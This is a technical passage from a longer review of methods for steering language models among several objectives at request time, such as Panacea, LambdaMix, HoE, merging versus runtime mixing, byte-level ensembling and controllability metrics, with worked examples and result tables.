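Panacea builds its adapter from pairs of vectors, each with a number that sets its strength. (These numbers are called singular values.) Some pairs are shared by all preferences and have strengths learned in training. The rest belong to one objective each, and their strength is the preference weight multiplied by a learned scale s:

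output = Wx + (shared part) + s × (w₁u₁(v₁·x) + w₂u₂(v₂·x) + w₃u₃(v₃·x))

Here v_i·x is a single number and u_i is a vector, so each objective has a rank-1 adapter. The scale is needed because the learned strengths were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than most preference weights. At each training step, Panacea draws random preference weights, inserts them into the model and trains on the objectives combined with the same weights. With eight shared pairs and three objectives, the adapter has rank 11 and adds about 0.5% to the arithmetic of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer.

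Zhong and colleagues prove that training can recover every best trade-off, meaning every combination of rewards in which one can rise only if another falls. The proof assumes that the adapted model can reach the optimum for every set of preference weights and can represent any distribution over answers. These assumptions are demanding for an adapter with one pair of vectors per objective in each matrix, though Zhong and colleagues call them easy to satisfy. In their experiments, with up to ten objectives, Panacea found better trade-offs than *Rewarded soups*. It also needs only one trained model, whereas merging needs one per objective.

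Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also trains one model on varying preference weights. One of its two main forms puts the weights in the prompt. The other uses them to set parameters, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as acting on the attention layers. The prompt version adds only a few tokens per request and works on any engine. If the preferences come after the system prompt, the server can also reuse the cached system prompt for every setting, because a cached block's label depends only on the text up to that point.

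*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes a newer method, LambdaMix, which keeps one full adapter per objective and trains the adapters together. In each training step, the model writes a group of answers to a prompt, using the adapters blended according to the preference weights. LambdaMix then rescales each reward, so that one with a wide range of scores does not dominate, and uses the same weights to combine the rescaled rewards into one score per answer. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. It starts with evenly balanced weights and gradually moves toward more extreme ones. The finished adapters fit the formula at the start of this section, so LambdaMix costs no more to serve than separately trained adapters of the same rank.

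Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with their own versions of Panacea, prompt-based CLP and HoE. Prompt-based CLP had the highest hypervolume of the methods other than LambdaMix on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives.

| Measure | LambdaMix | Prompt-based CLP |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.8735 | 0.7760 |
| Range of helpfulness scores across settings | 1.931 | 0.300 |
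| Range of harmlessness scores across settings | 1.982 | 0.379 |

CLP also responded more strongly to the preference weights than Panacea did, so Panacea would have given users even less control. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Panacea's assumptions are easy to satisfy, although Karouzos and Aletras had adapted both methods to a different training procedure, which may have put them at a disadvantage. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, however, HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

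Joint training took one run and two adapters, while training five models for fixed balances took five runs. At equal preference weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both rewards than any of the fixed models. However, joint training is less flexible because the adapters learn to work as a set. Adding a fourth objective would probably mean training all of them again, and a developer cannot include an existing adapter.

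### Starting from existing models

HoE is designed for developers who already have objective-specific models, even fully fine-tuned ones. It takes the difference between each model and the starting model and keeps only the strongest components as a low-rank adapter. It then merges these adapters into new ones for particular balances, such as equal parts helpfulness and harmlessness, with rules more elaborate than a weighted average.

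At serving time, HoE mixes the adapters whose preference weights are nearest to those the user requests. With adapters for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a request for (0.7, 0.3) becomes 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Small networks called routers can adjust these proportions for every token and layer. In one example, the helpfulness adapter dominated the opening words of an answer, and the harmlessness and humour adapters became more active later. Training the routers took two runs of about 3 hours on four A100 accelerators, compared with 42 hours for each objective-specific model.

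Li and colleagues tested HoE on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of prompts that none of the methods had trained on. The table gives reward scores, where higher is better.

| Prompts | Objectives | Plain merging | MOD | PARM | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoups | Helpful, harmless | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Psoups | Harmless, humorous | 0.49 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| Psoups | All three | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
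| HelpSteer2 | Helpful, harmless | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| HelpSteer2 | Harmless, humorous | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| HelpSteer2 | All three | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 1.01 |

HoE did best when humour was involved. For helpfulness and harmlessness on HelpSteer2, it scored lower than plain merging and barely higher than the untuned model's 0.63. The large gaps in the other rows may also come from the adapters, which were probably better than the models used for plain merging. A version of HoE with three single-objective adapters and one router scored 1.58 on the second row, more than three times the score of plain merging, but in a separate test with two objectives, adding one router to the single-objective adapters brought only modest gains.

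Extracting adapters from fully fine-tuned models also requires a fairly high rank. Li and colleagues found that rank 128 was enough for assistant tasks but not for mathematics, and they recommend 256. Similarly, in the BitDelta tests, a low-rank approximation equivalent to about rank 128 did badly on grade-school mathematics.

At rank 256, three adapters add 37.5% to the arithmetic of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, so prefill would be noticeably slower. Memory use would also rise. Li and colleagues report that HoE has 7.64 billion parameters in total on Llama 2 7B, but a single rank-256 adapter on all of that model's linear layers has 0.64 billion, and three would have 1.9 billion. The reported size, and perhaps the reported latency of 1.23 times that of a single model, may therefore apply to smaller adapters than the ones they recommend.

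## Which models can be merged and which can be mixed

Copies of one starting model can be either merged or mixed at runtime. Merging normally requires a shared architecture and starting model, while runtime mixing requires only a shared vocabulary and access to the full logits.

### Why merging needs the same architecture

Averaging combines two models parameter by parameter, so every parameter in one needs a counterpart in the other. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next, while the 13-billion-parameter version has 40 layers and passes 5,120. Their matrices therefore have different shapes, and eight layers of the larger model have no counterpart in the smaller one.

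Small changes can cause the same problem. Developers sometimes add tokens to the vocabulary during fine-tuning, for example to mark the start of a tool call. Each new token adds a row to the matrices used to read and predict tokens, so these matrices no longer match those in the other copies. This is easy to fix by dropping the extra rows or adding them to every copy.

For models with different architectures, a developer can train a single new model to imitate the combined predictions of several others, as the 2024 method FuseLLM does. In *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested a FuseLLM model trained on the predictions of OpenChat-3.5 and a 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model. It averaged 53.9 over five benchmarks, below the 55.6 and 58.2 of the two models it learned from. It was as fast as OpenChat but, like any fixed merge, offered no per-request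 control.

### Why merging needs the same starting model

Two networks can have identical shapes and still average badly, because training does not fix which part of a layer does which job. Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers and should return them unchanged. Its first hidden unit carries the first number and its second unit carries the second. Another network does the same task with the units swapped. In matrix form, the networks are

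first network: incoming [1 0; 0 1], outgoing [1 0; 0 1]
second network: incoming [0 1; 1 0], outgoing [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 0), both return (1, 0). In their equal average every entry is 0.5, and the merged network returns (0.5, 0.5). It returns the same for (0, 1), so it can no longer tell the two inputs apart.

The units in a layer with ten hidden units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands of units. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly end up with different orderings. Fine-tuned copies of a model start with its ordering and normally keep it.

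Rame and colleagues limit their method to copies of a pre-trained model and note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. Some methods try to fix this by reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging, but in 2023 Rame and colleagues described the results as moderate. Reordering also requires every unit to have a counterpart in the other network, which is not the case when the layers differ in width or number.

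### The sign-flip test

Shi and colleagues tested the sign-flip failure described earlier on trained models. They tuned one copy of T5-Large, an older text-to-text model, for relevance and another for factuality. They then reversed the sign of every number in the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one copy.

The altered copy behaves exactly as before, because the two sign changes cancel in the attention scores, which set how strongly one token draws on another. With the original copies, merging and runtime mixing performed about equally well at 11 settings of the preference weights. After the sign changes, merging performed noticeably worse than runtime mixing.

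The size of the damage follows from a short calculation. Suppose the two copies had nearly the same Q and K before the reversal, and the altered copy has preference weight w. The merged query matrix is then

−wQ + (1 − w)Q = (1 − 2w)Q

and the key matrix shrinks by the same factor, so every attention score is multiplied by (1 − 2w)². At w = 0.1 the scores keep 64% of their size, and at w = 0.3 they keep 16%. At equal preference weights they are all zero, so the layer can't use the content of the tokens to decide which ones matter.

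Even without such tricks, a merge of compatible models can miss the best trade-off. In a proof, Shi and colleagues use three models that each favour one of three answers. Each model gives its answer a logit of 1, which is the product of two parameters that both equal 1. Merging multiplies both parameters by the model's coefficient λ, so the logit becomes λ². At preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which runtime mixing produces. Merging with these weights as coefficients gives 0, 1/9 and 4/9. No other coefficients reach the ideal logits, because they would have to add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39, and merging coefficients must add up to 1. The loss is small here, as the preferred answer gets a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.45.

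### Mixing models of different sizes

Runtime mixing doesn't depend on the models' internals, so it can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general user preferences. All three belong to the Tülu 2 family. The table lists the preference weights in the order coding, safety, general. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the other metrics.

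| Model or mixture | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model (7B) | 41.68 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model (13B) | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model (13B) | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| Mixture (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| Mixture (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.37 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| Mixture (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.12 | 44.0 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

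The last mixture beat the coding model on all four measures, including coding. With equal preference weights, however, the mixture scored lower on coding than any single model, so a developer has to test the settings instead of assuming that a mixture's results will fall between those of its members. Shi and colleagues tried only three settings, which they say they did not select carefully, so better ones may exist.

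The mixing formula offers a partial explanation. When all the models share a starting model, its probabilities cancel out neatly. With different starting models, the mixture becomes

p_start,1(y)^w₁ × p_start,2(y)^w₂ × p_start,3(y)^w₃ × exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + w₃r₃(y)) / β)

so the preference weights blend the underlying models as well as the objectives. At equal weights, two-thirds of the influence belonged to models that were poor at coding. Code is also unforgiving, since a compromise between two valid ways of writing a line may not be valid itself. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the coding model had learned from example answers and not from a reward.

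### What goes wrong when tokenizers differ

If two models number their tokens differently, the server could try to match the tokens by their text. This works for a token that both models have, but the models may split the same word differently. Yun and colleagues give the example of "Sofia", which one model writes as "So" plus further tokens and another writes as a single token. If the mixture picks "So", the second model has to continue from a beginning that almost never appeared in its training data. In their example, this produced a stray character, and the error then repeated through the rest of the answer.

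The effect on the probabilities can be large. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for OLMo 2, a small open model whose tokenizer has a single token for " world", including the space. After "Hello", the model gave that token a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gave "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, even though the word was half written. The tokenizer never splits " world" this way, so the model had never learned to complete it.

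Yu and colleagues compared how several popular models split 5,000 common English words into tokens, and every pair agreed on more than 90% of the words. They concluded that conflicts can usually be ignored. That is reasonable for short answers, but at 95% agreement, a 300-word answer would contain about 15 words that the models split differently. Names, technical terms and other languages probably raise the number.

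Mixing seems to work less well when answers are long. Yun and colleagues averaged the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B with UniTE, a 2025 method that matches only each model's most likely tokens. On multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, the combination scored 69.4%, slightly above either model alone. On the MATH500 benchmark, where models write long solutions, it scored 59.6%, compared with 72.4% and 74.8% for the single models.

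### Matching the vocabularies

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to combine models, describes mismatched vocabularies as a substantial obstacle to combining predictions token by token. Several methods first translate the predictions into a common form.

*Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) translates every model's predictions into the vocabulary of one chosen model, normally the one with the most tokens. It learns the translation from the tokens that the vocabularies share. DeePEn, from *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (2024), describes each prediction by its relation to shared anchor tokens. It combines these descriptions, then searches for the matching prediction in a real vocabulary. Yu and colleagues report that the search adds 7% to 29% to the time for each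 token.

GaC needs no learned translation between vocabularies. It lists every token in any model's vocabulary and gives a token zero probability under each model that lacks it. The server averages the probabilities and picks a token, and each model's tokenizer converts the chosen text into that model's tokens. UniTE reduces the work by considering only a few likely tokens per model instead of the full vocabularies.

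The table shows GaC's average scores over five benchmarks and its speed, with the models on separate accelerators.

| Models | Scores alone | Score together | Time per token, slower model alone | Time per token, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 and SOLAR-10.7B | 55.6, 58.2 | 59.7 | 50.9 ms | 51.3 ms |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5-72B | 68.3, 60.6 | 68.0 | 150.3 ms | 154.0 ms |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B | 68.3, 68.3 | 71.1 | 150.3 ms | 151.6 ms |

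Averaging helped when the models were about equally good and hurt slightly when one was much weaker. The delay looks negligible partly because the models ran slowly, on code that Yu and colleagues had not optimised for speed. An extra 1.3 ms is less than 1% of a 150 ms step but would be more than a quarter of the 4.8 ms step in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example.

*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) requires the models' generated tokens to agree as text. The method needs no extra training, and on translation tasks it often outperformed either model alone.

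The combined list has a serious drawback for preference weights because it works with averages but not with the products that runtime mixing uses. Suppose both models are likely to write the name "Sofia". Model 1 has no token for "Sofia" and gives "So" a probability of 0.6, while model 2 gives "Sofia" 0.6 and "So" 0.01. At equal preference weights, the average is 0.305 for "So" and 0.3 for "Sofia". The product is zero for "Sofia", because model 1 gives it zero, and only √(0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08 for "So", so any unrelated token to which both models give 0.1 would score higher than either.

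### Converting tokens to bytes

Computers store all text as bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. If every model predicts the next byte instead of the next token, they all choose from the same 256 options, so the server can average or multiply their predictions.

Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, makes this conversion without retraining. It tracks every way the model's tokenizer could have split the text so far, including splits whose last token runs past the end of the text. For each possible next byte, it then sums the probabilities of the options that continue with that byte.

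Suppose the text so far ends in "So". Model 2 could have reached this point by starting "Sofia" (probability 0.30), starting "Some" (0.05), or writing the complete token "So", followed by a space (0.05). These add up to 0.40, so the next byte is "f" with a probability of 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, and "m" or a space with 12.5% each. Model 2 can now support the spelling of "Sofia" letter by letter without ever having to continue from an unfamiliar fragment.

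The conversion preserves the model's predictions, except for the small probability the model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. But rescaling after every byte still changes the mixture. Two models may agree on the first letter of a word but disagree on the rest, and a byte-by-byte product fixes that letter before the disagreement can affect it. Token-by-token mixing already makes the same kind of approximation, but over larger units.

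Hayase and colleagues averaged the byte predictions of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each and tested the combination on seven tasks. It scored higher than the best single model on five. On a word-prediction task, it scored 75.5%, compared with 72.7% for the best single model. Two of the five gains were under one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

They also used byte predictions for proxy tuning, where they guided the larger Llama 3.1 8B with a small tuned model and its untuned version from the unrelated OLMo 2 family.

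| Test | Large model alone | Small tuned model alone | Large model with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The guided model did far better than either model alone on mathematics and general knowledge, but only matched the small model on following instructions. This fits the earlier concern that the small models' capabilities limit guidance.

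The main drawback is speed. Llama 3.1 8B produced 182.7 bytes per second when generating tokens and 37.1 when generating single bytes, 4.9 times slower. An English token is four to five characters long, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from running the model once per byte. Three models taking turns on one accelerator would need about 15 times as long as one model generating tokens. Memory use increases much less, because the cache still holds entries for tokens, not bytes.

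ByteSampler supports the tokenizers of many recent open models, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3, DeepSeek V3 and gpt-oss. It does not support those of Gemma 1 to 3, Kimi K2 or Llama 2.

A faster alternative is to predict tokens that all the vocabularies share. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) suggests using the largest such set, with no expected loss of accuracy compared with bytes. The conversion must be exact, because simply discarding the other tokens would lose model 2's entire probability for "Sofia" instead of transferring it to "So". *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) uses a naive restriction to the shared tokens as a baseline.

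### When the server cannot see all the logits

Merging requires a model's parameters, so it can't include models offered only as an online service. Runtime mixing requires less access, but a service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens is not enough.

Suppose two models each return only their top two tokens. Model 1 returns A at 0.5 and B at 0.3, and model 2 returns C at 0.6 and A at 0.25. Model 1's probability for C can be anything from 0 to 0.2, because A and B account for the other 0.8.

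At equal preference weights, A gets √(0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.354 before rescaling, while C gets at most √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.346 and B can reach only about 0.21. A server that always takes the most probable token can therefore pick A. At preference weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A gets 0.29, but C could get as much as 0.48 or almost nothing, so the server can't determine which token is most probable. If it samples from the mixture instead, it needs the missing values in both cases.

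Guessing the probabilities of missing tokens is especially risky with a harmlessness model, because a short list omits the tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities. Treating all missing tokens as impossible would block harmless words too, while treating them as moderately likely would weaken the protection.

### Different chat formats

Before a chat model reads a conversation, the server wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. This format, called a chat template, differs between model families and sometimes between fine-tuned versions of one model.

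In runtime mixing, each model has its own cache, so each can take the conversation in its own format. Only the new answer has to be the same for all of them. However, the models may use different tokens to mark the end of the answer. If model 1 puts 90% on one end marker and model 2 puts 90% on another, multiplying the probabilities makes both markers unlikely, and the answer may continue past the point where both models would have ended it. The server must therefore treat the two markers as one option. ByteSampler automatically matches the tokens for the beginning and end of a text, but the developer has to match other special tokens by hand.

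A merged model processes the conversation only once, so it can use only one chat template. If the objective-specific models were trained with different templates, at least one of them contributes parameters trained on a format that the merged model is never given. The simplest precaution is to use the same template in every training run.

### Replacing the base model

When a developer moves to a newer base model with a different architecture, the old adapters no longer fit. If the shapes match, the adapters will load, but there is little reason to expect them to work unless the new base is a light update of the old one. The developer generally has to retrain for every objective and repeat the tests.

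The compute needed for training depends on the method. For 7-billion-parameter models, Shi and colleagues used three accelerators for 18 hours of reinforcement learning, or 54 accelerator-hours. Three objectives would take 162 accelerator-hours if each needed its own run. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers took two accelerators three hours, or 6 accelerator-hours.

With runtime mixing, the developer can replace the models one at a time, provided the new base model keeps the old tokenizer, whereas a merged model has to change all at once. For example, a new helpfulness model can run beside the old harmlessness model until the new harmlessness model is ready. During that time, the preference weights also blend the old and new base models, as in the mixed-size experiment, so the developer may have to adjust them.

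Small guidance models depend least on the base model. The developer can replace the large model and keep the guides, and with byte predictions the new model can even have a different tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues suggest reusing one pair of guides on any number of large models. This reduces training but slows generation for every request.

### What can be combined with what

| Models | Merging | Runtime mixing |
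|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies or adapters of one starting model | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of one starting model, one with added special tokens | Yes, after giving all copies the same tokens | Yes, after matching the tokens |
| Same architecture and tokenizer, trained separately from scratch | Possible, but the result is usually poor | Yes |
| Different sizes with the same tokenizer | No | Yes, but the preference weights also blend the underlying models |
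| Different tokenizers | No | By multiplying byte predictions, about five times slower, or by averaging over a combined vocabulary |
| A large model and a small guidance pair from another family | No | As guidance, through byte predictions |
| Adapters for an old base and a new base with a different architecture | No, train the adapters again | Yes, if the old base keeps running with its adapters and the tokenizers match |
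| A local model and an online service that returns a few probabilities | No | Only approximately |
| A local model and an online service that returns only text | No | No |

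## How closely the output follows the requested preference weights

Per-request control is useful only if changing the preference weights changes the answers in the way the user asked. It can fail because all the available trade-offs are poor, or because good trade-offs are matched to the wrong weights, so that a user who asks for more harmlessness gets less of it. Researchers therefore use one measure for the quality of the trade-offs and another for whether their order matches the order of the weights.

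### Hypervolume and the controllability score

Researchers typically run a system on the same prompts at several settings and average each reward over the answers. They then compute the hypervolume, the measure of dominated reward space described earlier, from a reference point worse than every result.

*Merge and Guide* measures controllability by comparing preference settings in pairs. A pair counts as correct if, for every objective, the setting with the larger preference weight also receives the larger reward. The controllability score is the share of correct pairs.

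The table gives invented helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for three systems, with (0, 0) as the reference point.

| Preference weights | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2.01, 1.99) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1.99, 2.01) |
| Hypervolume | 6 | 6 | 4.04 |
| Controllability score | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

For system A, the dominated region is three units high over the first unit of helpfulness, two over the second and one over the third, so its hypervolume is 6. System B reaches the same three points and has the same hypervolume. But a user who asks only for helpfulness gets less of it than one who asks for an even balance, so one of the three pairs is in the wrong order. System C orders every pair correctly, but its settings differ too little for any user to notice. A perfect controllability score is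 therefore of little use unless the rewards also cover a wide range.

The controllability score also works poorly with three or more objectives. For example, the settings (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) give the first objective the same preference weight, so the definition requires exactly equal rewards on that objective, which almost never happens. Hypervolume tends to rise with the number of settings tested, so two methods are comparable only if the test covers both equally well. Neither measure is specific to language models, and *RecSoup* (2026) uses both to evaluate merged models that recommend films and products.

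### The same settings under mixing and merging

Shi and colleagues compared mixing and merging on their three Llama 2 7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They ran both methods on 2,000 test prompts at ten settings that gave all three objectives some weight. The reward models used in training also scored the answers. Each setting's overall score is the weighted reward.

At equal preference weights, mixing scored 0.44 and merging 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement in the paper's abstract. Mixing scored higher at seven of the ten settings. Merging scored higher at the other three, where the weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Averaged over all ten settings, mixing scored 0.79 and merging 0.73.

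The percentage deserves some caution because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would not change any ranking, but would turn 0.44 and 0.39 into 1.44 and 1.39, which differ by only 3.6%.

The separate rewards are more informative than the total.

| Model or method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model alone | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
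| Harmlessness model alone | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Mixing, equal preference weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging, equal preference weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Merging at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Given the same preference weights, merging produced more helpful but less harmless and less humorous answers than mixing at all ten settings. This explains why merging did better overall only when helpfulness had a high weight. A developer who replaces one method with the other and keeps the old weights will change how the product behaves for every user.

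The last row suggests that the 12.8% gap has little to do with the quality of the merged models. Merging at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) instead of equal weights gives almost the same three rewards as mixing at equal preference weights, and the same average.

Which method followed the request more closely depends on what "equal" means. If it means that each reward should cover the same share of the distance from the worst to the best score among the three single models, merging came closer. It covered 48% of that distance on helpfulness, 49% on harmlessness and 43% on humour, while mixing covered 36%, 60% and 53%. Mixing was better if the goal is the highest average reward.

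But on the second reading, at least one single model earned a higher weighted reward than either combination at each of the ten settings. The humour model alone averaged 0.66. A user who asked for an even balance would probably not be happy with the humour model, so the weighted reward is a poor measure of balance. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, on which the case for mixing depends.

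### What the theory promises for mixing

In the ideal case from the first section, mixing gives exactly the model that maximises the weighted reward minus the penalty for drift. The humour model can therefore still get a higher reward, but only if it drifts more. Shi and colleagues could not check this directly because their method always takes the most probable token, so it has no probability distribution whose drift they could measure.

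The theory also gives the exact cost of using any other model. Its penalised score falls short of the best possible one by

β × KL(model ‖ ideal mixture)

so a method is good, in this sense, to the extent that its predictions resemble the ideal mixture's.

Real training stops short of the optimum. As the first section explained, the resulting loss is at most a fixed multiple of L, the largest error in any model's log-probabilities. Shi and colleagues put that multiple at 2e^C, in units of β, where C is an upper limit on how far the models have moved from the start, measured as a KL divergence. The loss is at most 5.4 times L when C = 1, but the limit rises to nearly 300 times L when C = 5, which is too loose to be reassuring. Shi and colleagues expect C to be small because developers penalise drift and often stop training early.

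Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They tuned three copies of Mistral 7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped training early to test mixing on undertrained models. At equal preference weights, the average over five quality scores was 59.5 for mixing, 57.8 for merging and 59.0 for the best single model. They repeated the test with models trained under three other penalties. Mixing beat merging each time, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, but the best single model beat mixing in two of the three cases. Each test used only 200 prompts.

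### What token-by-token decoding loses

The guarantee covers whole answers. Shi and colleagues prove that if a server could compare all possible answers and return the one with the largest weighted product, any answer more probable under the starting model would earn less weighted reward.

A server cannot compare all possible answers, so it chooses one token at a time, and the guarantee no longer holds. The following example has three possible answers of two tokens each, and both objectives have a preference weight of one half.

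| Answer | Starting model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| A, then y | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| B, then x | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both models begin with A 60% of the time, so the server picks A. The models then disagree sharply about the second token, and either choice leads to an answer with a product of 0.18. The answer that begins with B has a product of 0.40, is more probable under the starting model, and has a higher weighted reward. Under the formula for a penalised model, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability, plus a constant. For either answer that begins with A, training multiplied the probability by 1.8 in one model and by 0.2 in the other, so the two logarithms average −0.51, compared with 0 for the answer that begins with B.

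A server can reduce this loss with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them as they grow. The MOD algorithm allows for it, but Shi and colleagues kept only one partial answer in their tests. *Merge and Guide* tried beam search with a merged guidance model on summaries. Keeping four partial answers raised hypervolume from 2.68 to 2.93, but it lowered the controllability score from 0.982 to 0.964 and nearly doubled generation time. This system differs from a plain mixture, but the result suggests that choosing one token at a time loses a noticeable amount of reward.

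### Why merging has no such guarantee

Shi and colleagues prove that, for the KL penalty and nearly all the related ones, merging sometimes cannot produce the ideal mixture with any choice of coefficients. Their proof for the KL penalty is the three-answer example from the previous section, in which merging squares the coefficients and so cannot reach the ideal logits.

In that example with β = 1, the starting model has a penalised score of 0.333, the merged model 0.365 and the ideal mixture 0.370, so merging achieves about 87% of the possible improvement. The proof shows that merging can miss the optimum, but it doesn't show how far a merge of real language models usually falls short.

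A second difficulty is probably more important in practice. Even when some merge is optimal, its coefficients may differ from the preference weights. A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show this. Let the two rewards be

r₁(θ) = −4θ²  and  r₂(θ) = −(θ − 1)²

The first reward is highest at θ = 0 and the second at θ = 1, so these two values of θ are the objective-specific models. The curvatures, 4 and 1, set how quickly each reward falls as θ moves away from its best value.

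At equal preference weights, an even merge has θ = 0.5. The rewards are then −1 and −0.25, with an average of −0.625. If the first model instead gets a coefficient of 0.8 and the second 0.2, then θ = 0.2, the rewards are −0.16 and −0.64, and the average rises to −0.40. This is the highest average that any value of θ can reach. The first reward suffers four times as much from the same change in θ, so the merged model should stay closer to the first model. In general, the best coefficient for the first model is

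w₁k₁ / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the curvatures. A user with preference weights of 0.2 and 0.8 should get the even merge. The preference weights are the right coefficients for every request only if the two curvatures are equal.

With more parameters, the curvature can also differ from one direction to another, and then no choice of coefficients may be good enough. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with the two-parameter problem mentioned earlier, whose rewards are

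r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²  and  r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

At equal preference weights, the even merge has an average reward of −3.5. The best merge of the two models, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.71, reaches −2.86. The true optimum is −2.6, but no merge of these two models can reach it because it does not lie on the line between them. Better coefficients therefore recover about 70% of the gap between the even merge and the optimum.

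Nobody knows the curvatures for a real model, so a developer has to find good coefficients by testing several merges on held-out prompts. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses small learned networks to choose separate coefficients for each layer and adapt them to the text.

### Bone Soup's answer

Bone Soup, the merging variant introduced with the guidance models, trains its copies on blends of rewards, which reduces the need to search for better coefficients. In each blend, one objective gets the largest share, b, and the others split the rest equally. The value of b is the same in every blend, and Xie and colleagues require it to be above one half. They warn that if the blends are too even, the copies will be nearly alike and merging them will give the user little control.

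In the one-parameter example with b = 0.7, the first copy trains on 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and settles at θ ≈ 0.10. The second trains on 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂ and settles at θ ≈ 0.37. An even merge has θ ≈ 0.23 and an average reward of −0.403, close to the best possible value of −0.400. Training each copy on both rewards already accounts for their difference in curvature, so an even average is close to the optimum.

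However, Bone Soup does poorly at extreme preference weights. For a user who cares only about the second objective, it takes 1.75 times the second copy minus 0.75 times the first, which gives θ ≈ 0.57. The best value is 1, which plain merging would reach exactly by using the second objective-specific model unchanged. *Merge and Guide*, by the same team, proves that for two rewards of this form, Bone Soup beats plain merging over a wide middle range of preference weights, whatever the curvatures. With b = 0.7, that range includes at least the weights from 0.12 to 0.88.

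Training on a blend of rewards may itself improve results. In long-form question-answering tests with T5-Large, a copy trained on a blend that favoured factuality became more factual than a copy trained on factuality alone. Training on the single reward moved that copy away from its starting model faster and had to stop sooner. On three pairs of objectives, Bone Soup achieved higher hypervolume than plain merging: 0.35 versus 0.28, 0.86 versus 0.82 and 0.20 versus 0.17. Its controllability was equal to that of plain merging on the first pair and slightly lower on the other two.

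Some of that improvement may come from an extra step rather than from the blends. After merging, Bone Soup moves the parameters a little further from the starting model, by an amount the developer tunes on validation data. Plain merging, as Rame and colleagues defined it, doesn't include this step.

### A second comparison of the same methods

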